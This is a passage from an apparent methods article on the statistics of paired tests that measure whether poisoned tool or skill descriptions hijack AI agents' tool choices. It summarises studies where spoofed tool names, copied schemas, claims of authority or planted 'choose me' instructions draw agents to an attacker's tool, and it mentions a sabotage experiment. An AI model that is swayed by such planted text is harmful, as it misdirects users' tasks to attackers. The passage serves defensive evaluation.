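The standard error is √(0.22/100) = 0.047 with pairing and √(0.355/100) = 0.060 without it. Matching the precision of 100 pairs with separate task sets would require 100 × 0.355/0.22, or about 161 tasks in each set. That is 322 runs on 322 tasks instead of 200 runs on 100 tasks, and the extra tasks matter a great deal if someone has to write and check them by hand.

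*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same result for two models that answer the same questions. It splits each score into a random part and the average the model would get if asked that question repeatedly. The random parts of two separate runs are unrelated, so all the covariance comes from the averages. For an agent, these averages are the probabilities *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ of a call on task *i* in a clean and a poisoned run. Pairing adds precision only if tasks with a high *p*ᵢ also tend to have a high *q*ᵢ.

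### When does pairing help most?

Pairing helps most when some tasks make the attacker's tool far more tempting than others and the agent is consistent within each task. These three agents all have a clean rate of 15% and a poisoned rate of 35%:

| Agent | Both | Only poisoned (*b*) | Only clean (*c*) | Covariance | Standard error, 100 pairs | Tasks per set to match without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
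| Every task is equally tempting | 5.25 | 29.75 | 9.75 | 0 | 0.060 | 100 |
| The running example | 12 | 23 | 3 | 0.0675 | 0.047 | 161 |
| Tasks differ and the agent never wavers | 15 | 20 | 0 | 0.0975 | 0.040 | 222 |

The agent in the top row has a 15% chance of calling the tool in any clean run and a 35% chance in any poisoned run, so knowing the task doesn't help predict its choice. The counts in that row are expected values. The agent in the bottom row always calls the tool on 15 of the tasks, calls it on 20 others only when they are poisoned, and never calls it on the remaining 65.

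Pairing can also make the estimate less precise. Agent B, the erratic agent from the comparison of net and gross influence, called the tool in both runs on 12 tasks, whereas independent runs with the same rates would give about 17. The covariance between its runs is therefore negative, and its standard error is 0.075 with pairing and 0.068 without. This can happen if the poisoned wording leads the agent to call the tool mainly on tasks where the plain wording does not, and deters it on tasks where the plain wording does.

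### When the clean rate is zero

Many attack tests use a tool that the agent would hardly ever call without the poison. If *Y*(clean) is 0 on every task, its covariance with the poisoned outcome is zero. The variance of the paired difference then equals the variance of the poisoned rate, so pairing adds no precision.

The gain is also small when the clean rate is merely low. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the highest correlation that two yes-or-no outcomes with given rates can have. With a poisoned rate of 35%, it limits the benefit of pairing as follows:

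| Clean rate | Highest possible correlation | Largest possible cut in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0% |
| 1% | 0.14 | 5% |
| 5% | 0.31 | 24% |
| 15% | 0.57 | 55% |
| 30% | 0.89 | 89% |

In Sehwag and colleagues' experiment with o3, the attack rarely succeeded in one of the two conditions, so pairing could have cut the variance by at most 10%. Pairing is similarly limited when an attack almost always succeeds, and the covariance is zero if it succeeds on every task.

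What pairing still provides is evidence that the clean rate is zero, or close to it, on these same tasks. Suppose the agent calls the tool in 35 poisoned runs and in none of the 100 clean ones. If the clean runs had used other tasks, a sceptic could suggest that the tool happened to suit those 35 tasks and that the agent would have called it anyway. With pairs, the tester can point to a clean run of each of the 35 tasks in which the agent did not call it. A true clean rate of up to about 3% would still fit the data, by the earlier rule of 3/*n*. (This works only if the clean tool list includes the attacker's tool.)

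### How many tasks?

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. A tester can plan for this by guessing the share *s* of pairs that will be discordant and the ratio *r* of *b* to *c* among them.

Among *m* discordant pairs, the expected value of *b* − *c* is *m*(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1), and its standard deviation is √*m* if there is no effect. The result is significant if *b* − *c* exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. For that to happen 80% of the time, the expected value has to be about 0.84 standard deviations higher still, or 2.80 in total. Setting *m*(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1) equal to 2.80√*m* and solving for *m* gives

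*m* = 7.85 × ((*r* + 1)/(*r* − 1))², and *n* = *m*/*s*

Suppose a tester expects 20% of pairs to be discordant, with three calls only in the poisoned run for every one only in the clean run. Then *m* = 7.85 × (4/2)² = 31.4, and *n* = 31.4/0.20 = 157 tasks. The paired difference would be 0.20 × 2/4, or 10 points. Other combinations give these numbers of tasks, with the paired difference in brackets:

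| Ratio of *b* to *c* | 10% of pairs discordant | 20% discordant | 40% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 1,963 (2 points) | 982 (4 points) | 491 (8 points) |
| 2 to 1 | 707 (3.3 points) | 354 (6.7 points) | 177 (13.3 points) |
| 3 to 1 | 314 (5 points) | 157 (10 points) | 79 (20 points) |
| 7 to 1 | 140 (7.5 points) | 70 (15 points) | 35 (30 points) |

The running example, with *s* = 0.26 and *r* = 7.7, would have needed only 52 tasks. Even the exact McNemar test has about 80% power with that many. Kotawala's formula uses a slightly smaller variance and gives 44, which is a little too low for an effect this large.

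*Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) points out that power depends on how the discordant pairs split, so the expected difference in rates isn't enough to plan a test. Detecting a 10-point difference takes 157 tasks if 20% of pairs are discordant, but 314 if 40% are. With *n* tasks and a share *s* of pairs discordant, the smallest difference that a test detects 80% of the time is 2.80√(*s*/*n*). For 100 tasks with 26% discordant, that is 14 points.

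*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, uses this formula to compare two kinds of improvement. Injecting evidence changed whether the answer was correct for only 2.5–7.5% of questions, while changing which video frames the model saw did so for a larger share. A 3.0-point gain from injection was therefore stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection on the same number of questions.

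The discordant share is usually harder to guess. A tester who knows only the likely rates can assume that the two runs of a pair are unrelated, which overstates the share for most agents. With rates of 15% and 35%, this assumption gives *s* = 0.15 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 = 0.395 and requires 78 tasks instead of 52. A small pilot gives a better estimate. Medical trials sometimes revisit the sample size partway through, without revealing which treatment is doing better or changing the difference they set out to detect. A tester could do the same with a script that counts the disagreements in the first 50 pairs without reporting which run contained the call.

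Several standard calculators return the number of tasks per group for two independent samples. Kotawala shows that multiplying this number by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing gives about half the correct number of tasks when the two rates are close. For rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this shortcut gives 515 tasks with G*Power or R's `pwr`, but the correct number is 1,028.

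Showing that an attack makes little difference requires a separate calculation. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses *n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *s*/*margin*², where *s* is the share of discordant pairs and the true difference is assumed to be zero. With 10% of pairs discordant and a margin of 5 points, this gives 248 tasks. That is the right number for a tester who only wants to rule out an increase. But the paper applies the formula to two-sided margins, where both one-sided tests have to succeed, and 248 tasks give only a 60% chance of that. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises the chance to 80% and the number of tasks to 343.

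### How much has pairing helped in practice?

In Miller's worked example, two models' scores each have a variance of 1/12, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Miller concludes that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, and that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. This seems to be an arithmetic error. The covariance is 1/24, so the paired variance is 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12. Pairing therefore halves the variance, and 727 questions are enough.

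Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. Across Kotawala's 40 comparisons of five open models on four benchmarks, Miller's formula for unpaired data required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference was close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of one model. The difference between two independent samples would have about twice that variance, so pairing roughly halves the number of questions needed for the same precision.

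Singh compared models with compressed versions of themselves. The original and the compressed model agree on most questions, so the gain is larger:

| Study | What it compared | Questions needed without pairing, as a multiple of those needed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier models | 1.4 to 3.3 (calculated from the correlations) |
| Kotawala | Open models of similar size | 1.3 to 5.4, median 2.15 |
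| Wang | Models of similar accuracy | About 2 |
| Singh | A model and its compressed version | 2.3 to 14.7 by benchmark, 4.2 overall |

Wang also split the total variance into two parts, question noise and answer noise. Question noise arises because a different set of questions would have given a different result, and answer noise because a model can answer the same question differently each time. After pairing, answer noise was usually larger, but on one coding benchmark question noise became larger when the temperature fell from 0.8 to 0.2.

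On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model with 50% accuracy has to differ from another by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many answers to each problem lowers that threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of problems, but not the noise from randomness in the models' answers.

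The three agents in the earlier table illustrate this split. One is equally likely to select the attacker's tool on every task, so all its variance is answer noise, and repeating the runs could remove nearly all of it. Another always makes the same choice when a task is repeated, so all its variance is question noise, which only more tasks would reduce.

The formulas apply to clean and poisoned runs because they hold for any pair of yes-or-no outcomes. The measured gains transfer less well. Two models' results are correlated because the same questions are hard for both, whereas an agent's clean and poisoned runs are correlated because the attacker's tool suits some tasks better than others. Using the same model in both runs makes a large gain more likely, as in Singh's comparisons, but a low clean rate can eliminate it. Wang's data come only from tests of whether answers are correct, so answer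 noise may be a larger or smaller part of the total when an agent chooses between tools.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) is closer to an attack test because it compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Most of the noise again came from the model's own randomness, while the language model that scored the answers contributed only 2–16% of the variability. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the design could detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time. For models that gave it 85% or 63% of the time, the smallest detectable shift was roughly 6.5 to 11 points. Small increases are likewise easier to detect in an attack test when the agent rarely calls the attacker's tool in clean runs, because the results vary less.

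The coding experiment of McAllister and colleagues paired clean and attacked runs. With Qwen 3.5 2B and a correcting agent, 100 pairs gave about the same precision as two unpaired sets of 470 problems each. Even so, the smallest loss the test would detect 80% of the time was about 7 points, so the observed loss of 0.6 points is weak evidence that the saboteur was harmless.

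## What if the agent chooses differently each time?

An agent whose choices vary between runs produces discordant pairs even when the poison has no effect. If it calls the tool with probability 0.3 in every run, clean or poisoned, then out of 100 tasks an average of 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 will have the call only in the poisoned run, and another 21 will have it only in the clean run. It would be false to report that "the attack hijacked 21 tasks", because the poison did not change how likely the agent was to call the tool.

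On average *b* − *c* is zero, with a standard deviation of √42 ≈ 6.5, so the paired difference would fall within 13 points of zero in about 95% of such tests.

A tester can't work out from the selection rate alone how many discordant pairs to expect from chance. An agent that always calls the tool on 30 of 100 tasks and never on the other 70 has a selection rate of 30%, but two identical runs of it would never disagree. The expected number of discordant pairs in each direction is Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the agent calls the tool on task *i*. To estimate this sum, the tester has to run the same version of each task twice.

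### A second clean run

The simplest check is to run every clean task again and compare the two clean runs as if one of them were poisoned. Here is an invented result for the 100-task example:

| Comparison | Call only in the first clean run | Call only in the other run |
|---|---|---|
| First clean run and poisoned run | 3 | 23 |
| First clean run and second clean run | 4 | 4 |

On 85 tasks, the agent did not call the attacker's tool in the first clean run. Across those tasks, it called the tool 23 times in the poisoned run and 4 times in the second clean run, so about 19 of the 23 calls go beyond what a rerun would produce, though there is no way to tell which 19. The 4 is also uncertain, since a count that small could easily have been 1 or 10. The 3 pairs in which the poison seemed to deter the agent need no special explanation, because 4 calls from the first clean run also disappeared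 in the second.

Comparing the poisoned run with only the first clean run would not account for this variation. Some tasks without a call in one run will have one in the next just because the agent's choices vary.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) contains an accidental test of how much results vary between identical runs. It describes a chain of language model agents that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient. The researchers removed one agent at a time and reran the chain on 624 patients to see what each agent contributed. But the agents they removed run after the ranking is complete and can't change it, so all the differences came from calling the ranking agent again at temperature 0.3. In one comparison, the correct disease moved into or out of first place for 57 patients. The largest difference in overall accuracy was 2.4 points (exact McNemar *p* = 0.063), which would have looked like evidence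 that the agent writing up the result was harming the ranking.

Kaplan's October 2026 instrument, which measures how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, has such a null test built in. Each of 40 set-ups answered every question twice, and the two sets of answers should have differed only by chance. On questions about self-interest, the difference averaged 0.6 points across the set-ups, though it was about 3 points in a typical one. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, and about 2 would be expected by chance. It excluded zero in one case for questions about human oversight and in none for harmful requests. Intervals that excluded zero in 10 of 40 such comparisons would be too narrow.

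The second clean run should differ from the first in every incidental way that the poisoned run does. Kaplan also measured one unmodified model on different server instances, and its results varied by up to about 3 points. If the poisoned runs take place on another server or another day, two clean runs made on the same server at the same time will understate the ordinary variation.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

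The same input can give different outputs even at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable token. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server usually processes several requests in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can change the order of the additions. The effect is tiny, but it can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost tied. The model then continues from a different token, and everything after it may differ.

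On a hosted model, the tester can't control which other requests share the batch. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, ran the same 1,540 questions through GPT-4o-mini six times at temperature 0. The number of correct answers varied by up to 13, or 0.84 percentage points. More individual answers may have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

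Some studies of tool selection assume that the agent makes the same choice each time. Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, study an attacker who publishes enough tools to fill the retriever's shortlist and push out the legitimate ones. They first define the attack success rate as an average over the agent's possible choices, but then set the temperature to 0, "making tool selection deterministic", and replace the average with one observed choice per request. However, their agents were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, all hosted models.

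The assumption probably had little effect on the main result. In the larger collection of tools, the attacker's tools filled the shortlist for 91% of requests, and for those requests the agent could choose only an attacker's tool or none. One choice per request also gives the right success rate on average. But it can't support a claim about any single request, or a close comparison between models. The models' success rates ranged from 94.6% to 96.1%, a gap of seven or eight requests out of 500, and without reruns we can't tell whether that exceeds ordinary variation.

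### How much do agents vary?

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of this variation. The researchers tested three open-weight models in two agent programs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Each combination of model and program ran through the full set ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend, for 60,000 task attempts in all. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs with the same settings. In one program, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks at temperature 0. Results varied both for models on the researchers' own servers and for one reached through Mistral's hosted service.

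Even when the total score varies by only a few points between runs, the results on individual tasks change far more. A standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of these results, is 7.5 tasks out of 500. If tasks vary independently, the variance of the total, 7.5² ≈ 56, equals Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), which is also the expected number of discordant pairs in each direction. Two identical runs would therefore disagree on about 112 tasks, or 22%. This figure is rough because ten runs give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, but another of their results also suggests that individual tasks vary a lot. With DeepSWE-preview, all five attempts succeeded on 15.5% of tasks and at least one succeeded on 52.9%, so the five attempts had mixed results on 37% of tasks.

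The sources disagree about how much temperature 0 reduces variation between runs. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports a large reduction, with the remaining variation limited to the few items on which the model finds two options almost equally likely. Bjarnason and colleagues found no reduction, and in some settings an increase. The length of the runs may explain the difference. Their agents repaired software, which takes many decisions in a row, and the runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One early near-tie can lead to a different solution.

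These studies scored whether a task succeeded, but an agent can succeed with different tools. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much the choice of tools varied. Six models each ran 19 tasks ten times at temperature 1, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. Ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 different tool sequences for the most consistent models and 3.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The average similarity between sequences was 0.87, where 1 means all ten were identical. It was lower for deliberately vague requests (0.79) than for clear ones (0.89). Tests of attacker-tool selection may resemble the vague requests, because they usually offer several tools that could do the job. However, two sequences can differ just because the agent called one tool twice, so these figures probably overstate how often a yes-or-no score for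 selecting the attacker's tool would change.

All of those models are now old. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images and tools, reran everything three times with the newer GPT-5.4 and found a standard deviation of 1.2 points in the success rate. When a language model graded the same recorded runs three times, the standard deviation was 0.95 points. Checking the log for the selected tool's identity avoids this variation in grading.

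Zhan and colleagues measured whether the agent called an attacker's tool. Up to 23.7% of outcomes changed between identical runs at temperature 0, and more of them changed when success rates were near 50%. But when the researchers ran identical prompts twice within one experiment, the success rates differed by at most 1.4 points. With 400 cases, these maximums amount to about 95 changed outcomes and a net change of fewer than 6, though they may come from different models. A tester who counted only *b* could have reported dozens of hijacked tasks after running the same test twice.

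### Using repeated runs

By running each version of a task several times, a tester can estimate how likely the agent is to call the attacker's tool. For each task, the tester calculates the share of runs in which the agent calls the tool, separately for the clean and poisoned versions, and subtracts the clean share from the poisoned share. The tester then averages these differences over the tasks.

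Three tasks with ten runs of each version might look like this:

| Task | Clean runs with a call | Poisoned runs with a call | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a price into euros | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +0.7 |
| Suggest places to eat | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | +0.1 |
| Find a library's opening hours | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | −0.1 |

The average is 0.23, or 23 points. A single pair of runs per task would have given much less information. In the restaurant task, the agent would probably have called the attacker's tool in both runs, so the pair would have shown no increase. In the library task, if the true probabilities of a call are 0.4 in clean runs and 0.3 in poisoned ones, a single pair has an 18% chance of showing a call only in the poisoned run, even though the poison made a call less likely. Ten runs are still few for judging one task, and the library task's difference of −0.1 could easily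 be due to chance.

The first clean run doesn't have to be matched with the first poisoned run, the second with the second, and so on. Different matchings give different values of *b* and *c* but the same average difference.

Repeats reduce the answer noise described earlier but not the question noise. With *n* tasks and *k* runs of each version, the variance of the average difference is

(σ² + *w*/*k*) / *n*

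Here σ² measures how much the true effect varies between tasks, and *w* measures the randomness in the agent's choices. We calculate *w* by averaging *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) over tasks, where *q*ᵢ is the probability of a call in a poisoned run.

Suppose σ² = 0.10 and *w* = 0.25, and the tester can do 400 runs. With 200 tasks and one pair each, the standard error is √(0.35/200), or 4.2 points. With 20 tasks and ten pairs each, it is √(0.125/20), or 7.9 points. For a fixed number of runs, new tasks always give at least as much precision as repeats. Repeats are worthwhile when good tasks take a lot of work to write, or when the tester wants to know which tasks the attack affects.

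### Ten repeats of 20 tasks are not 200 tasks

It is a common mistake to treat ten pairs from each of 20 tasks as 200 independent pairs. The error is easiest to see with an agent that never wavers. Suppose the poison draws it to the attacker's tool on 4 of the 20 tasks, puts it off on 1 and changes nothing on the other 15. Running everything ten times gives the same answers ten times over:

| Analysis | *b* | *c* | Paired difference | 95% interval | Exact *p* |
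|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As 200 separate pairs | 40 | 10 | 15 points | 8 to 22 points | 0.00002 |
| As 20 tasks | 4 | 1 | 15 points | −8 to 38 points | 0.375 |

Repeating the same 20 tasks made the result look overwhelming but added no information about other tasks. The tester could have made *p* as small as they liked by running those 20 tasks more often.

Real agents' choices vary between runs, so repeating a task adds some information. How much depends on ρ, the correlation between the differences in two pairs from the same task. The usual formula multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. In the example with 400 runs, ρ = 0.10/0.35 = 0.29, so the design effect is 3.6 and the 200 pairs carry as much information as about 56 pairs from different tasks.

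Kaplan asked each question in six wordings and measured design effects from 0.9 to 3.0 for questions about self-interest. A value of 3.0 means that 360 replies give about as much information as 120 independent ones. In the same paper, Kaplan criticises a misalignment evaluation with only eight questions, because it has only eight independent units however many replies it collects.

Resampling whole tasks corrects the interval. This method, a task-level or cluster bootstrap, works as follows for the 20 tasks:

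1. Draw 20 tasks at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every clean and poisoned run of each task drawn.
3. Calculate the average difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

For the agent whose choice never changes between repeated runs, the interval runs from −5 to 35 points. That is slightly too narrow, as bootstrap intervals tend to be with so few tasks. Chandrahas's software library includes this kind of resampling for repeated answers to one question and for questions that share a passage.

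The other common correction is a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations from the average within each task before squaring them:

SE = √(Σ over tasks of (sum of the task's deviations)²) / (number of pairs)

If a task's ten pairs all deviate in the same direction, their sum is large and so is its square. In the example, the standard error is √455/200, or 10.7 points, compared with 3.4 points when all 200 pairs count as independent. The wider interval in the table also includes a small correction for having only 20 tasks. A permutation test should likewise flip the sign of a task's whole difference instead of flipping each pair separately.

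The correction matters only for claims about tasks beyond the 20. For an operator whose agent performs exactly these 20 tasks every day, the repeats are enough to show that the poison raises the selection rate on them by 15 points.

### Shared templates, tools and attack texts

Different tasks can also be near-copies. If a script makes 100 tasks from ten templates by changing the city or the date, an attack that works for one city probably works for another. With a correlation of 0.3 within templates, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 tasks give about as much information as 27 independent ones. The tester should resample whole templates, keeping every task in each template and every run of each task.

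Jawad and Brunel's 500 test requests are rewordings of ten target tasks, and they build a separate set of attacking tools for each task. To calculate an interval that also covers other tasks, one should therefore treat the results as ten groups of 50.

Groups can also overlap, because tasks from different templates may include the same attacker's tool. Resampling by template then misses any correlation the shared tool causes. A tester can calculate the interval once by template and once by tool and report the wider one, but even that is too narrow if results are strongly correlated within both templates and tools. With only three or four groups, neither the bootstrap nor a clustered standard error is reliable, so it is better to show the result for each group.

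Many tests use a single attack text throughout. Resampling the tasks cannot show how the result would change with another text. Such a test can support the claim that this text raises the selection rate on tasks of this kind, but not a claim about poisoned descriptions in general. To support the broader claim, the tester needs to assign a range of texts to tasks at random and treat all tasks with the same text as one group when resampling.

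### Requiring significance in every run

Zhan and colleagues dealt with reruns another way in their September 2026 study, by requiring significance in each of three to five runs. All the runs of a configuration used the same 400 cases. The researchers report the largest *p*-value and a range that covers the intervals from all the runs.

The rule that every run must be significant prevents a researcher from running a test five times and publishing only the best result. It is an intersection–union test of the claim that the effect is present in every run. If the effect is absent from even one run, that run has at most a 5% chance of being significant, so the chance of a false alarm across all the runs is also at most 5%. This holds however strongly the runs depend on each other.

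Requiring every run to detect the effect reduces statistical power. If each run had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the runs were independent, three runs would all detect it 51% of the time and five runs 33% of the time. The actual loss is smaller because runs on the same cases tend to agree, but each extra run can only make the rule harder to satisfy. Averaging the runs for each case would instead make the estimate more precise with each added run. Zhan and colleagues also averaged the runs when they ran the whole benchmark, using a bootstrap that resampled each case together with all its repeats.

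The rule probably missed a real effect in two of three samples. The effect was the smallest difference the researchers established, the gap on Qwen3-8B between attacks with special tokens and attacks with ordinary ones. In the first sample of 400 cases, the gap was 8.1 points and was significant in every run. In two further samples it was 4.9 and 6.9 points, and neither sample passed the rule. When the researchers ran all 510 cases, the gap was 7.1 points and was again significant in every run.

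The rule also doesn't protect against an unrepresentative set of cases, since every run uses the same ones. For one kind of attack on Llama-3.1, the gap ranged from 50.2 to 55.3 points across different samples of cases, and rerunning a single sample would not have revealed that variation.

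## What have paired tests of agents found?

Few published studies show how often an attacker's text changed an agent's choice of tool on the same task. Research on tool choice usually reports only rates, from which nobody can recover *b* and *c*. The studies that print both counts mostly measure something nearby, such as whether the agent's final answer was correct. (Zhan and colleagues ran paired tests on calls to an attacker's tool, but both runs in each pair contained an attack.)

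*Attractive Metadata Attack* (2025) reports that in one setting, a Gemma3-27B agent selected the attacker's tool in 99.3% of cases, and the attack's success rate was 83.1%. A defence lowered the success rate to 60.8%, but lowered the selection rate only to 96.0%.

*MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for studying the security of MCP, counts an attack as successful if the agent either uses the malicious tool or produces a result that fits the tool's purpose. Attacks that described their tool as the best succeeded more than 70% of the time, but each attack had only ten runs. For example, eight successes in ten runs would have a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94%. Sneh and colleagues did measure a clean rate for every tool, but they too published only rates.

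### Twelve versions of one attacker's tool

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured attacker-tool selection directly. In their experiment, one server offers a legitimate tool that fetches a dataset and stores it, and a second server offers the attacker's tool. They varied three features of the attacker's tool:

- The name was either unrelated to the task or identical to the legitimate tool's name.
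- The description was unrelated to the task, copied from the legitimate tool, or reworded to add claims of approval and security.
- The schema was either compatible, meaning that it accepted the arguments the task needs, or incompatible.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. Each of five models received the same ten requests five times in every condition, for 3,000 runs in all. The requests were wordings of one task, and half stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. Each run could end with a call to the attacker's tool, a call to the legitimate tool, a request for clarification or a failure, though no run failed.

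Averaged over the five models, the agents selected the attacker's tool at these rates:

| Attacker's description | Unrelated name, incompatible schema | Unrelated name, compatible schema | Same name, incompatible schema | Same name, compatible schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 28.0% |
| Copied | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 78.0% |
| With claims of authority | 0% | 23.2% | 16.0% | 78.4% |

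The features interact strongly. With a copied description, making only the schema compatible raised the rate from 0% to 4.4%, and making only the name identical left it at 0%. Making both changes raised the rate to 78.0%, compared with the 4.4% expected if the two effects added up. A tester who changed one feature at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much.

In five conditions, no model called the attacker's tool. These are useful controls because the tool was listed and the agents could have called it. Agents evidently don't call a second server's tool just because it is there. But an irrelevant or unusable tool is an easy control, and testing one doesn't measure how often an agent would call an honest competitor that does the same job.

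The condition closest to an honest competitor has an unrelated name, a copied description and a compatible schema. Adding claims of authority to that description is much like adding the extra sentence to `city_guide`. This comparison gives the following results for each model:

| Model | Attacker's tool, copied description | Attacker's tool, claims of authority | Clarification, claims of authority |
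|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 42% | 56% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 22% | 50% | 0% |

With the copied description, no model asked for clarification, and Gemini used the legitimate tool in every run. When the attacker's tool claimed authority, Gemini used the legitimate tool in only one of 50 runs. A yes-or-no score would record the 42% and leave out the other 56%.

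The two rates of about 78% are harder to interpret. When the attacker's tool has the same name as the legitimate one, a copied description and a schema that accepts the same arguments, the model has almost no basis for choosing between them. An agent with no preference would pick the attacker's tool half the time, so the baseline is 50%. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 picked it in all 50 runs. The wording is unlikely to explain this, so the cause may be the order of the list or how the client handles two tools with the same name. Anbiaee and colleagues do not report the order, and listing the tools the other way round might have reversed the result.

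The finding still supports the paper's main argument that a client needs some verified link between a tool and its provider, but it doesn't measure how persuasive the attacker's text was. In this condition, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for clarification in 94% of runs and called the attacker's tool in the other 6%, so it never chose the legitimate tool on its own.

Anbiaee and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on one particular name. With an unrelated name, a compatible schema and claims of authority, GPT-5.4 had selected the attacker's tool in 4% of runs. Across five unrelated names, the rate averaged 24.8%, and the standard deviation between names was also 24.8 points. They calculated a 95% interval of 19.9% to 30.5% by treating all 250 runs as independent. An interval based on the five names would run from 0% to about 56%, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would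 respond to other names. GPT-5.4's rate varied much less with the wording of the authority claims, averaging 3.6% across five versions with a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

In another experiment, the attacker offered up to ten tools at once. An agent choosing at random among ten attacker's tools and one legitimate tool would pick an attacker's tool 91% of the time, so some increase is likely even without persuasion. When the attacker's tools had the same name, an unrelated description and a compatible schema, the rate at which Qwen3.7 Max picked one rose from 40% to 100% as their number increased from one to ten, while the rate for DeepSeek V3 fell from 28% to 0%.

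### What two rates reveal about *b* and *c*

DeepSeek V3 called the attacker's tool in 11 of 50 runs with the copied description and in 25 of 50 with claims of authority. Suppose we treat these as 50 pairs, with the copied description as the clean version. If *a* pairs had a call in both runs, then *b* = 25 − *a* and *c* = 11 − *a*. The number *a* can't be more than 11, and it could be as low as 0, because 11 and 25 add up to less than 50. The two extremes are:

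| Pairs with a call in both runs | *b* | *c* | Paired difference | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14 | 0 | 28 points | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 25 | 11 | 28 points | 0.029 |

In the first case, adding the claims of authority only ever made the agent switch to the tool. In the second, adding them made the agent drop the tool in 11 pairs. The published rates are consistent with both cases and any case in between. Both *p*-values are also too small, because the 50 pairs come from ten wordings of one task.

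Anbiaee and colleagues also report how often consecutive repeats of a request led to the same tool. For DeepSeek with the copied description, this happened 65% of the time, so the choice changed in 14 of 40 comparisons between identical runs. If every run had an independent 22% chance of a call, we would expect a change in 2 × 0.22 × 0.78 = 34% of comparisons, close to the observed 35%. DeepSeek's choices therefore look nearly random from one run to the next. In that case, *b* would be around 19 or 20 and *c* around 5 or 6, with the exact counts depending on which repeats the tester matched.

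If the clean rate is zero, the two rates determine the counts. Qwen3.7 Max never called the attacker's tool when it had the copied description, but called it in 10 of 50 runs when the description included claims of authority. This gives *b* = 10 and *c* = 0, with an exact *p*-value of 0.002. But the result was the same in all five repeats of every request, so the ten calls came from two of the ten requests. Counting each request once gives *b* = 2, *c* = 0 and *p* = 0.5.

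### Choosing between an original and an altered copy

A tester can also put the original tool and a copy that does the same job but has altered text on one list, and have the agent choose between them. If the alteration has no effect and nothing else favours either version, the agent should choose the altered copy 50% of the time. The test is then the same coin-toss calculation as the exact McNemar test, with choices of the altered copy in place of *b* and choices of the original in place of *c*.

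Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, used this design for installable skills. They took 100 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and made four altered versions of each by adding one sentence to the description: an exaggeration of what the skill could do, an instruction to choose it, a claim that it was actively maintained, or a claim that it was secure. They wrote five requests that suited each skill, which gave 100 × 4 × 5 = 2,000 trials for each of four models.

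On average, the agents chose the altered skill in 77.6% of trials, or about 3.5 times as often as the original. All four models favoured the altered skills, and Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B chose them more than 80% of the time. Exaggerated claims and direct instructions had the strongest effects. (The 2,000 trials share 100 skills, so an interval for other skills should come from resampling whole skills.)

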